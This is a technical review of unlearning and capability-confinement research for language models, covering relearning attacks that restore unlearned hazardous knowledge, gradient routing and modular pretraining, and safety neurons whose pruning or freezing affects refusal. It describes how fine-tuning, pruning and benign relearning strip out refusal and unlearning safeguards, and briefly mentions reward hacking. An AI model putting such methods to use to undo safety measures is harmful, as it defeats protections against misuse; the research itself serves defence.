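Unlike fact editing, which replaces one answer with another, unlearning aims to leave the model as if it had never seen certain facts. These might be a person's phone number or technical details that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers have most reason to want unlearning for models with public weights, since anyone can train those further. But unlearning is of little use if further training brings the facts back. Researchers might prevent that by changing exactly the weights that hold the facts, if they could find them.

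### Three families of methods

Gradient-based methods run training in reverse. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, the texts it should forget. Nothing limits how far the error can rise, so this easily ruins the whole model. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on a retain set, the texts the model should still handle well:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

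Suppose $\alpha$ is 2. A change that raises the error by 0.5 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set lowers $L$ by 0.3, so training moves the model toward it. If the retain error rose by 0.3 instead, $L$ would increase by 0.1. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and a simpler version, SimNPO, make smaller forgetting updates once the forgotten text has become unlikely, which limits the damage.

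Representation-based methods scramble the model's activations. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

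where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets the size of the push. On hazardous text, later layers receive something close to noise. On other text, they receive nearly what they did before. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU disturbs a short window of layers and updates very few weights. But nothing in the objective refers to where the model stores the knowledge.

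Localize-first methods choose the components before changing them. AlphaEdit, which also appears in the fact-editing experiments, rewrites MLP matrices in layers identified by causal tracing. MemFlex finds modules where the forget and retain sets produce different gradients, and trains only those.

### The relearning test

If a model fails questions about the forget set, it may have lost the facts or merely stopped producing them. Researchers often try to tell which by fine-tuning the model on those facts and measuring how quickly it produces them again. But the model could be learning them from scratch, and there is no reliable estimate of how long that would take.

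*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem with the test described earlier. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of those facts (T), and tested it on the rest (V), which can't be guessed from T.

They used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, WMDP questions, and questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

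$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, counting only models whose accuracy on retained material had dropped by 5% or less. This overstates recovery somewhat, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, the rate would be 88%, but only 80% of the accuracy above chance would have returned. Even so, most of the knowledge was clearly still in the models.

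Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that facts learned during fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining, so the many experiments that use such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks raised WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points in the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 in one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because their general behavior had already collapsed.

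### Planting facts in known weights

Testing whether unlearning changes the right weights requires knowing which weights hold the facts, and a search for them may pick the wrong ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts.

The researchers started with two models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, and 1,200 invented people, each with an email address, phone number, birth city, driver's license number and other details. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, called a mask, with no overlap between masks. They then continued pretraining the models on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with 3.4 billion tokens about the people. Training on text about a person changed only the weights in that person's group's mask, while training on ordinary text could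 change all the weights.

The masks left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers. The researchers then fine-tuned only those last two layers, using LoRA, to teach the models to answer questions about people. The smallest masks that worked were 5%, because the models did not memorize the data well enough with 1% or 2%.

The forget set contained three groups, so its masks covered 15% of the eligible weights. Boglioni and colleagues tested SimNPO, AlphaEdit, MemFlex and a method they call OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference but changes only the weights in the forget set's masks.

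They measured precision as the probability that a random weight inside those masks ranks above a random weight outside them, when all weights are ranked by how unlearning changed them. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried several ways of ranking the changes and gave each method its best score. These are the results for email addresses, with the 1B model first in each column:

| Method | Precision | Share of forgotten answers still reproduced | Change in MMLU score, in points |
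|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500, 0.500 | 63.2%, 37.1% | +0.1, +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500, 0.500 | 36.8%, 1.6% | −1.5, −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515, 0.512 | 17.7%, 9.8% | −1.8, −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915, 0.911 | 1.6%, 1.6% | −1.2, −1.5 |

The second column of results counts matching tokens. Precision was similar for the other three kinds of data, at 0.500 to 0.516 for the existing methods and 0.910 to 0.914 for OracleGrad.

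AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only some parts of the network, so they would score close to 0.5 even if they chose the right weights within those parts. But their precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it within those parts alone. SimNPO can suppress most of the answers while changing weights almost indiscriminately. OracleGrad's precision is high by design because it can't change anything outside the masks. A score of 0.915 is about what we would expect if it changed 83% of the weights inside them and no others.

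The researchers then attacked the unlearned models by repeating the fine-tuning of the last two layers, using data about other people whose details the model had memorized. They asked about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted a leak if the right answer appeared at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked the least. Because the attack data never mentioned the forgotten people, the leaked details must have survived unlearning.

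For phone numbers and license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. In one comparison, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the license numbers of exactly the same people, so some data may be hard to erase whichever weights a method targets.

The models were also in different states before the attack. After AlphaEdit, the 1B model still reproduced 63% of the email text it was meant to forget, so many of its leaks probably reflect poor unlearning rather than recovery. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data, so some of that model's resistance to the attack may come from general damage. The fairest comparison is between MemFlex and OracleGrad on email addresses in the 7B model. With either method, the model still reproduced 1.6% of the text and its MMLU score fell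 by 1.5 points, but the MemFlex model was more vulnerable to the attack.

That supports the idea that targeting the right weights makes unlearning last longer. But OracleGrad also uses a different objective from SimNPO, and Boglioni and colleagues didn't compare OracleGrad with gradient difference confined to a random 15% of the weights. That control would show how much of the benefit comes from the location.

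### What LACUNA leaves open about movement

The masks record which weights could change while a model trained on text about each person, but the finished model may also depend on other weights to recall that information. Training on ordinary text kept updating the whole network in between, so other weights could have adapted to the masked ones and become necessary for recall. Those other weights probably didn't store a second copy of the data, because the ordinary text was unlikely to mention invented people.

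OracleGrad's success doesn't settle this either, because gradient difference can suppress an answer without erasing whatever stores it. A more direct check would be to reset the masked weights to their values from before the model learned about the people and see whether the details disappear.

The data was also unlikely to move at any stage of training in this design, because the instruction tuning and the attack both changed only the last two layers, which lie outside every mask. To test for movement, researchers could continue training all the model's weights on texts that still mention the people, save copies along the way, and apply OracleGrad with the old masks to those copies. If the old masks stopped working while the model could still produce the details, the details would have come to depend on other weights.

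### Choosing layers by what they do

Ordinary models come without masks, so developers have to locate the knowledge themselves. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is causal tracing rather than localization in general. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it favors those that extract a fact the model has already looked up. Editing them can leave the fact available to other components.

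They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays. Certain MLP layers, called the lookup layers here, add the sport to the athlete's representation, and later components carry it to the position where the model answers. To find the lookup layers, they fitted probes to predict the sport at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They changed the same number of weights whether they trained the layers chosen by causal tracing or the lookup layers.

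Next, they retrained each model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with any other choice of location.

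Probing gave similar results. Probes could still identify the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, and they were least accurate after lookup edits. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, but the relearning result doesn't have that problem.

The relearning result depends on one task with only three sports. When Guo and colleagues changed the answer for every athlete in one sport, a model could infer the answer for half the athletes from the other half. With more varied facts from CounterFact, no model relearned anything, whichever components they had edited. Boglioni and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Hwiyeong Lee and others, who found that unlearning worked no better when it targeted the parameters that localization had picked out.

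Such mixed results may arise partly because the right layer depends on the input. *TULIP* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts activations from a model that knows a fact into one that never learned it. If the second model then produces the fact, the activations must already have carried it. In causal tracing, the model that receives the activation also knows the fact, so its later layers might supply the answer. The layer where activations began to carry the fact varied widely across forgotten tokens. From that layer on, the model that had never learned the fact could read it out as well as the model that knew it, so those layers held nothing specific to the fact for unlearning to remove. A fixed set of layers will therefore be too late for some facts and include unnecessary layers for others.

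### What relearning reverses

Poor targeting explains why knowledge survives unlearning, but not why a little training on other material brings it back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on Yi-6B, then fine-tuned it on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. They measured drift as how far, on average, each layer's activations had moved along the original model's two main directions of variation.

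| Learning rate | Stage | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| 0.000005 | After unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.000005 | After relearning | 80.0% | 65.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | After unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133.2 |
| 0.00003 | After relearning | 2.1% | 1.8% | 104.6 |

At the lower learning rate, the model seemed ruined but recovered almost completely. The forget-set result could reflect either recovery or new learning, because the model trained on those texts. But retain-set accuracy also came back, even though the model didn't train on the retain set, so that ability must have survived. At the higher rate, unlearning seems to have destroyed the model.

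Xu and colleagues found one case between these extremes. A method that selectively updates influential weights lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The method also lowered retain-set accuracy by 14 points, and it was still 12 points below its original level after that training. They did not retrain this version on the forgotten texts, though in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

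### Some directions recover faster than others

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which directions account for the recovery, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation on the forget set, and unlearning mainly changed activations along those. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions.

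Under a simplifying assumption that the network responds linearly to small weight changes, they derive

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If an attack recovers 95% of the change along one direction, it recovers only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Intuitively, many facts share the dominant directions, so training on any of them pushes the activations back, whereas minor directions are more specific to individual facts.

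Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), excludes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss calculation. They combined it with CIR, an older method that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's split. The base method, MLP Breaking, makes MLP outputs as different as possible from the originals.

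| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to it cut the rise in accuracy from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher starting accuracy. The attacker's final accuracy fell by only 5.6 points. Leaving out the same number of random directions gave 37.6%, no better than CIR alone, so it matters which directions the method avoids. The general-knowledge score fell only from 65.1% in the original model to 64.7%, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

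### Why unrelated text can bring facts back

A model can relearn unlearned material even when the new training data seems harmless. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a model that had unlearned material about Harry Potter. Training it on text about other characters, without Hermione Granger's name, led it to produce the name again. Researchers call this benign relearning, and a natural explanation is that the new text and the unlearned text share a topic.

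Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence structure does more than a shared topic to bring back unlearned facts. Their model had learned about 200 fictional authors and then unlearned ten of them. The researchers tried to recover the ten names by training the model on one of two sets of questions. The first asked for other details about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, while the second restored names within a few updates.

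This seems to have happened because unlearning suppressed the wording around the names more than the names themselves. Answers to the forgotten questions all began with something like "The full name of the author is", and the model's error rose more on those repeated words than on the names. Training on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the names again.

The two sets also ask for different types of fact, which could be the cause instead of the wording. But Yoon and colleagues then changed only the wording, by rephrasing the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, the names no longer returned. Unlearning with the reworded questions also damaged the model less, although its answers about the authors it should have remembered were still poor.

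### Several blocks instead of one

If a single mechanism suppresses many facts, that would explain why training on some of them brings back the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this mechanism an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. The equivalent term for fine-tuning is an override.

Their method is meant to make the model build several inhibitors. They split the facts into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while practicing B and C, then unlearns A and B while practicing C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage should create an inhibitor that affects only A, since the model still has to answer questions about B and C. Retraining on B would then remove the inhibitors that cover B but leave the first one working.

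They tested this on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. Retraining on C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26%, close to guessing, after layered RMU. But the protection works in only one direction. Retraining on A raised accuracy on C to 50% with the layered version, compared with 45% without it. Training on raw text about C instead of multiple-choice questions also weakened the protection, raising accuracy on A to 36%.

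Qian and colleagues partly located the effect in a one-layer transformer that predicts sequences of three tokens. They replaced the attention weights of a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning with those of a model that had gone through layered unlearning. Relearning one task then restored accuracy on the other to 52%, compared with 75% without the replacement and 51% in the model with layered unlearning. Replacing the embeddings made little difference. In this tiny model, the resistance to relearning therefore depended on the attention weights. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the 7B model.

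### Fast recovery doesn't show where the knowledge is

The return of facts in V shows that they survived unlearning, but it does not show that they moved. The original components may be intact, and relearning may have only removed an inhibitor. A spare copy may have survived damage to the main one and taken over. Or relearning may have built a new route to a representation that unlearning had cut off. All three could produce the same rapid rise in accuracy.

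Some evidence favors the first explanation. In Yi-6B, relearning returned activations almost to what they were before unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a finding by Hong and colleagues that unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the final MLPs responded, but not the vectors those neurons add to the residual stream. Neither result shows which components the relearned facts depend on, because different weights can produce similar activations.

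Lee and colleagues offer a better way to test whether unlearning erases knowledge. They compare three models: one that knows the facts, one that never saw them, and one that has unlearned them. They copy activations at one layer from the model that never saw the facts into the model that knows them, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Then they repeat this with activations from the unlearned model. If the log-probability falls by 2.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. The overall score averages the layers that matter, weighting each by the size of its first drop.

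They tested the score on 60 models, half of which had trained on the facts. Given one random model from each half, the score ranked the one that had not seen the facts higher 97.1% of the time. They also had unlearned models relearn facts, but to check whether the score was reliable, not to find where the facts returned.

None of the experiments described here identifies the components that relearned facts depend on. LACUNA's models would be well suited to finding them. Researchers could unlearn a group of people with SimNPO, then retrain all the weights on half of that group until the other half's details return. They could then reset the masked weights to their values from before the model learned about anyone. If this removed the recovered details but left the model's other abilities intact, those details would still depend on the masked weights. If the details survived, other weights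 could supply them. The researchers could then repeat the reset on a copy saved before unlearning to check whether those other weights could already do so.

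## Can a capability be confined to chosen parameters from the start?

Developers who use unlearning have to find knowledge that training has already spread through a network. They could avoid this search by choosing a few parameters before training, confining the knowledge to them, and deleting them afterward. The main alternative is data filtering, which removes texts containing that knowledge from the training data. Researchers treat a filtered model as the standard for removal because it never learns from the removed texts, but training on any texts the filter misses still affects the whole network.

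### Controlling which weights an example can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed changing only the backward pass of training, which works out how each weight should change. For a component $v$, they replace the usual gradient of the loss $L$ with

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

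where the sum covers every component $u$ that uses $v$'s output. Ordinary training sets every $\alpha$ to 1. Setting one to 0 for a particular example blocks the gradient along that connection, so the weights behind it can't learn from the example by that route. Boglioni and colleagues used a related restriction to plant personal details in known weights.

In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons made the model much worse on all text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology documents, its loss was 0.18 above the original on virology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

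Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. It treats three kinds of training example differently:

| Example | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget (labeled as the target subject) | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Retain (labeled as other material) | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
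| Unlabeled | Whole network | All weights |

With plain gradient descent, the update rule would be

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\,f\,g_R, \qquad \theta_O \leftarrow \theta_O - \eta\,b\,g_O$$

Here $\theta_R$ are the reserved weights, $\theta_O$ the others, $g_R$ and $g_O$ their gradients, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The switch $f$ is 0 for retain examples and 1 otherwise, and $b$ is 0 for forget examples and 1 otherwise. After training, the developer sets $\theta_R$ to zero. The retain examples prepare the network for this because it processes them without the reserved weights during training.

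SGTM calculates the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. Cloud and colleagues' version blocks gradients during the backward pass, which also changes what other layers learn and allows examples from the forget set to update some weights outside the reserved part.

### Why unlabeled examples can end up in the right place

Some texts about the target subject will lack a label, and SGTM lets those update every weight. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the model still stores most of what it learns from these texts in the reserved part, an effect they call absorption. Training on labeled examples first builds useful features in the reserved part. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

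The earlier example of two heads that share a job shows how this could work. Suppose the output is $r+s$, where $r$ comes from the reserved part and $s$ from the rest of the network. The output should equal 1, and the loss is $(r+s-1)^2$. When $r$ and $s$ are both zero, the gradient for $s$ on an unlabeled example is −2. If labeled examples have already raised $r$ to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.2, so the rest of the network learns a tenth as much from the same example.

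In this toy case, $r$ and $s$ always receive equal gradients. Absorption would be stronger if the reserved part also received a larger share of each update. To check whether it does, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They measured the gradients from test stories without masking, dividing the size of each part's gradient by the size of its weights. By this measure, Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the reserved part, and English stories produced larger gradients in the rest.

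This supports absorption, but the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. The size of an update also doesn't show what the model learned from it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a related method to confine reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. In exploratory runs on toy tasks, they didn't find as strong a separation between gradients.

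### Measuring leakage

Even with absorption, some knowledge reaches the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measure this by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to do equally well:

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens SGTM trained on}}$$

In one run, a model trained with SGTM saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish in its training data. After the parameters chosen to hold Spanish were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses.

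Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabeled. The reserved part had one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer at every size, so its share of the network shrank even as leakage fell.

These percentages may be too low. Deletion can make some words extremely unlikely, which can raise the loss even if the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other experiments but not in this one. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

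### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers compared SGTM with weak filtering, which removes biology articles, and strict filtering, which also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science.

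They express each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less compute than its full training run. They also fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to regain baseline |
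|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filtering | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | | | 13 million |

Filtering has negative penalties because those models used the freed training time to train on more general text. On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for filtering.

RMU, which scrambles a trained model's activations on the target subject, was much easier to reverse than the other methods. SGTM needed as much relearning as strict filtering but kept more knowledge of related subjects. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of the biology in the original training data. The difference between 92 million and 85 million is only 25 training steps, so I wouldn't read much into it.

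The SGTM model's weaker general knowledge could also have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to have general knowledge similar to the SGTM model's. The SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the removal was superficial.

The SGTM model also never learned much biology. Its biology penalty was already 85% before deletion. Letting biology texts update more of the shared weights and enlarging the reserved part reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable version for trusted users and a safe public version therefore has to accept less complete removal.

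### Does the knowledge return after deletion?

Researchers have since tested resistance to relearning in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small removable modules to every MLP layer, one for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Their method, GRAM, trains each module on all texts about its subject but trains the shared weights on only some of them.

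Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting the modules gave results close to data filtering, both immediately and after fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject. Larger models regained less of what an unfiltered model of the same size could do. But the original training data grew with model size while the amount of fine-tuning data stayed the same, so fine-tuning was a relatively weaker attack on larger models. The researchers expect a larger attack to partly restore knowledge even in filtered models.

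Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each source of text its own small set of MLP neurons from a common pool. One of their 1-billion-parameter models learned the Harry Potter books this way. After switching off the books' neurons, they fine-tuned the model on some passages and tested it on others. It relearned the books about as fast as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning within 10 steps.

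Their explanation is that shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every other source, while a source's own neurons receive far fewer, so the source's own neurons learn its particular facts first. The shared neurons then get little further training on those facts, and later updates gradually erase whatever they had learned about them.

### Does it stay confined if ordinary training continues first?

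A different problem arises if a developer trains the whole model normally after the confined training and only then deletes the reserved part. Normal training doesn't use the masks, so weight decay or noise could move the function into the rest of the network, just as they can move a network between any equally good solutions. General abilities could also come to depend on the reserved part, because the model is no longer trained with that part removed.

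Neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues tested this, and both list post-training as an open question. The closest test is in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses three mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Each MLP layer in these models contains many experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Jin and colleagues started with models that had already learned hazardous biology, so they had to move the knowledge, not just confine it. Their method, REX, works as follows:

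1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weaken the originals.
2. Train only the new experts on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text, while teaching the router to send each kind of text to the right experts.
3. Remove the new experts and apply RMU to what remains.
4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model normally, and remove them again before release.

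The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of instruction data that excluded the life-science material. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models from step 3 without putting the experts back. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
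| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned after removal | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Removing the new experts alone left most of the knowledge in place, so REX had moved only part of it. But removing the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 made almost no difference, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. In the same model, SGTM's masking rule alone left accuracy at 68.4%. The rule controls where new learning goes but doesn't remove knowledge already stored in other weights.

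When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 after removal, accuracy returned almost exactly to its level before RMU. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid RMU's suppression of knowledge that was still in the original weights. Fine-tuning probably didn't reteach the models biology, since the data excluded the life sciences.

Fine-tuning restored less accuracy when the experts were left in place. Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts absorb updates related to the hazardous subject. The experts may also keep the model's error on such text low, leaving less to correct in the original weights. Accuracy rose most in Intern-S2, whose full model had also lost the most biology accuracy before fine-tuning.

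After fine-tuning and removal of the experts, cybersecurity accuracy was between 1 point lower and 5 points higher than before fine-tuning. Removing the experts still reduced general knowledge only slightly, so the models had not come to depend on them for other tasks.

These results suggest that separation can partly survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the data contained little about the target subject that could have spread to other weights. For a stricter test, researchers could turn off the masks in a finished SGTM or GRAM model, continue training on text that includes the target subject, and delete the reserved parameters from successive checkpoints. If deletion hurt performance on the subject less and less while the intact model stayed equally good at it, the other weights would have taken over the knowledge or learned a copy of it.

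### Labels, overlapping knowledge and model size

Before training begins, developers have to decide what they may later want to remove. Ghosal and colleagues note that their method can't handle a removal request that doesn't match a source defined in advance. *EMO* (2026) avoids subject labels by making all the tokens in a document use the same limited set of experts, which encourages groups of experts to specialize. But developers would then have to locate the experts that hold knowledge of a hazardous subject.

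Labels don't have to be complete. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of the relevant texts, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. Developers using SGTM can leave doubtful texts unlabeled instead of discarding them. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering matched one 85% of the way through. They removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier may consistently miss the same kind of text. Ward and colleagues tested monitors that always missed certain kinds of reward hacking. Deleting the reserved part of the model often reduced those kinds too, but this can fail when what the reserved part learns doesn't extend to them.

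Some capabilities may overlap too much to separate. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score. Someone who wants a model to help with medicine but not with weapons would lose some of its medical ability too.

The strongest evidence for confining knowledge from the start comes from models with at most 5 billion parameters, and most of it concerns how well they predict text. SGTM's models were too small for meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind unfiltered models of their own size. A large model could therefore know about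 as little of a subject as one trained on filtered data and still know enough to be dangerous.

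## Does freezing or repairing safety neurons preserve refusal during fine-tuning?

Confining a capability to chosen parameters has to be planned before training starts, but refusal is usually already in the model when someone wants to protect it. A company may let customers fine-tune its model on their own data, and even harmless data can make the model answer requests it used to refuse. One safeguard is to find the neurons that refusal depends on and freeze them during fine-tuning, or repair them afterwards.

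### How researchers find safety neurons

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-chat by estimating how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \text{average of }\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. They scored the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected those that ranked high only on refusals. They call these safety-critical neurons, although each is a single weight. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they deleted the top-scoring weights for refusal without excluding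 those that also ranked high on ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, ranked whole neurons and input channels instead. Units that mattered only for safety made up 1.3% of the same model, and removing them raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 10% to 66%. About 71% of the units served both safety and general usefulness.

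A third method compares a model's activations before and after safety training. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activations of 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. This recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety score, while doing the same with random neurons from the same layers had no effect. They found essentially the same neurons in repeated runs. But their safety training could only rescale neurons' activations, so neurons had little opportunity to take on new roles.

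### Freezing most of a model still didn't protect it

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuned the model on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
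| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

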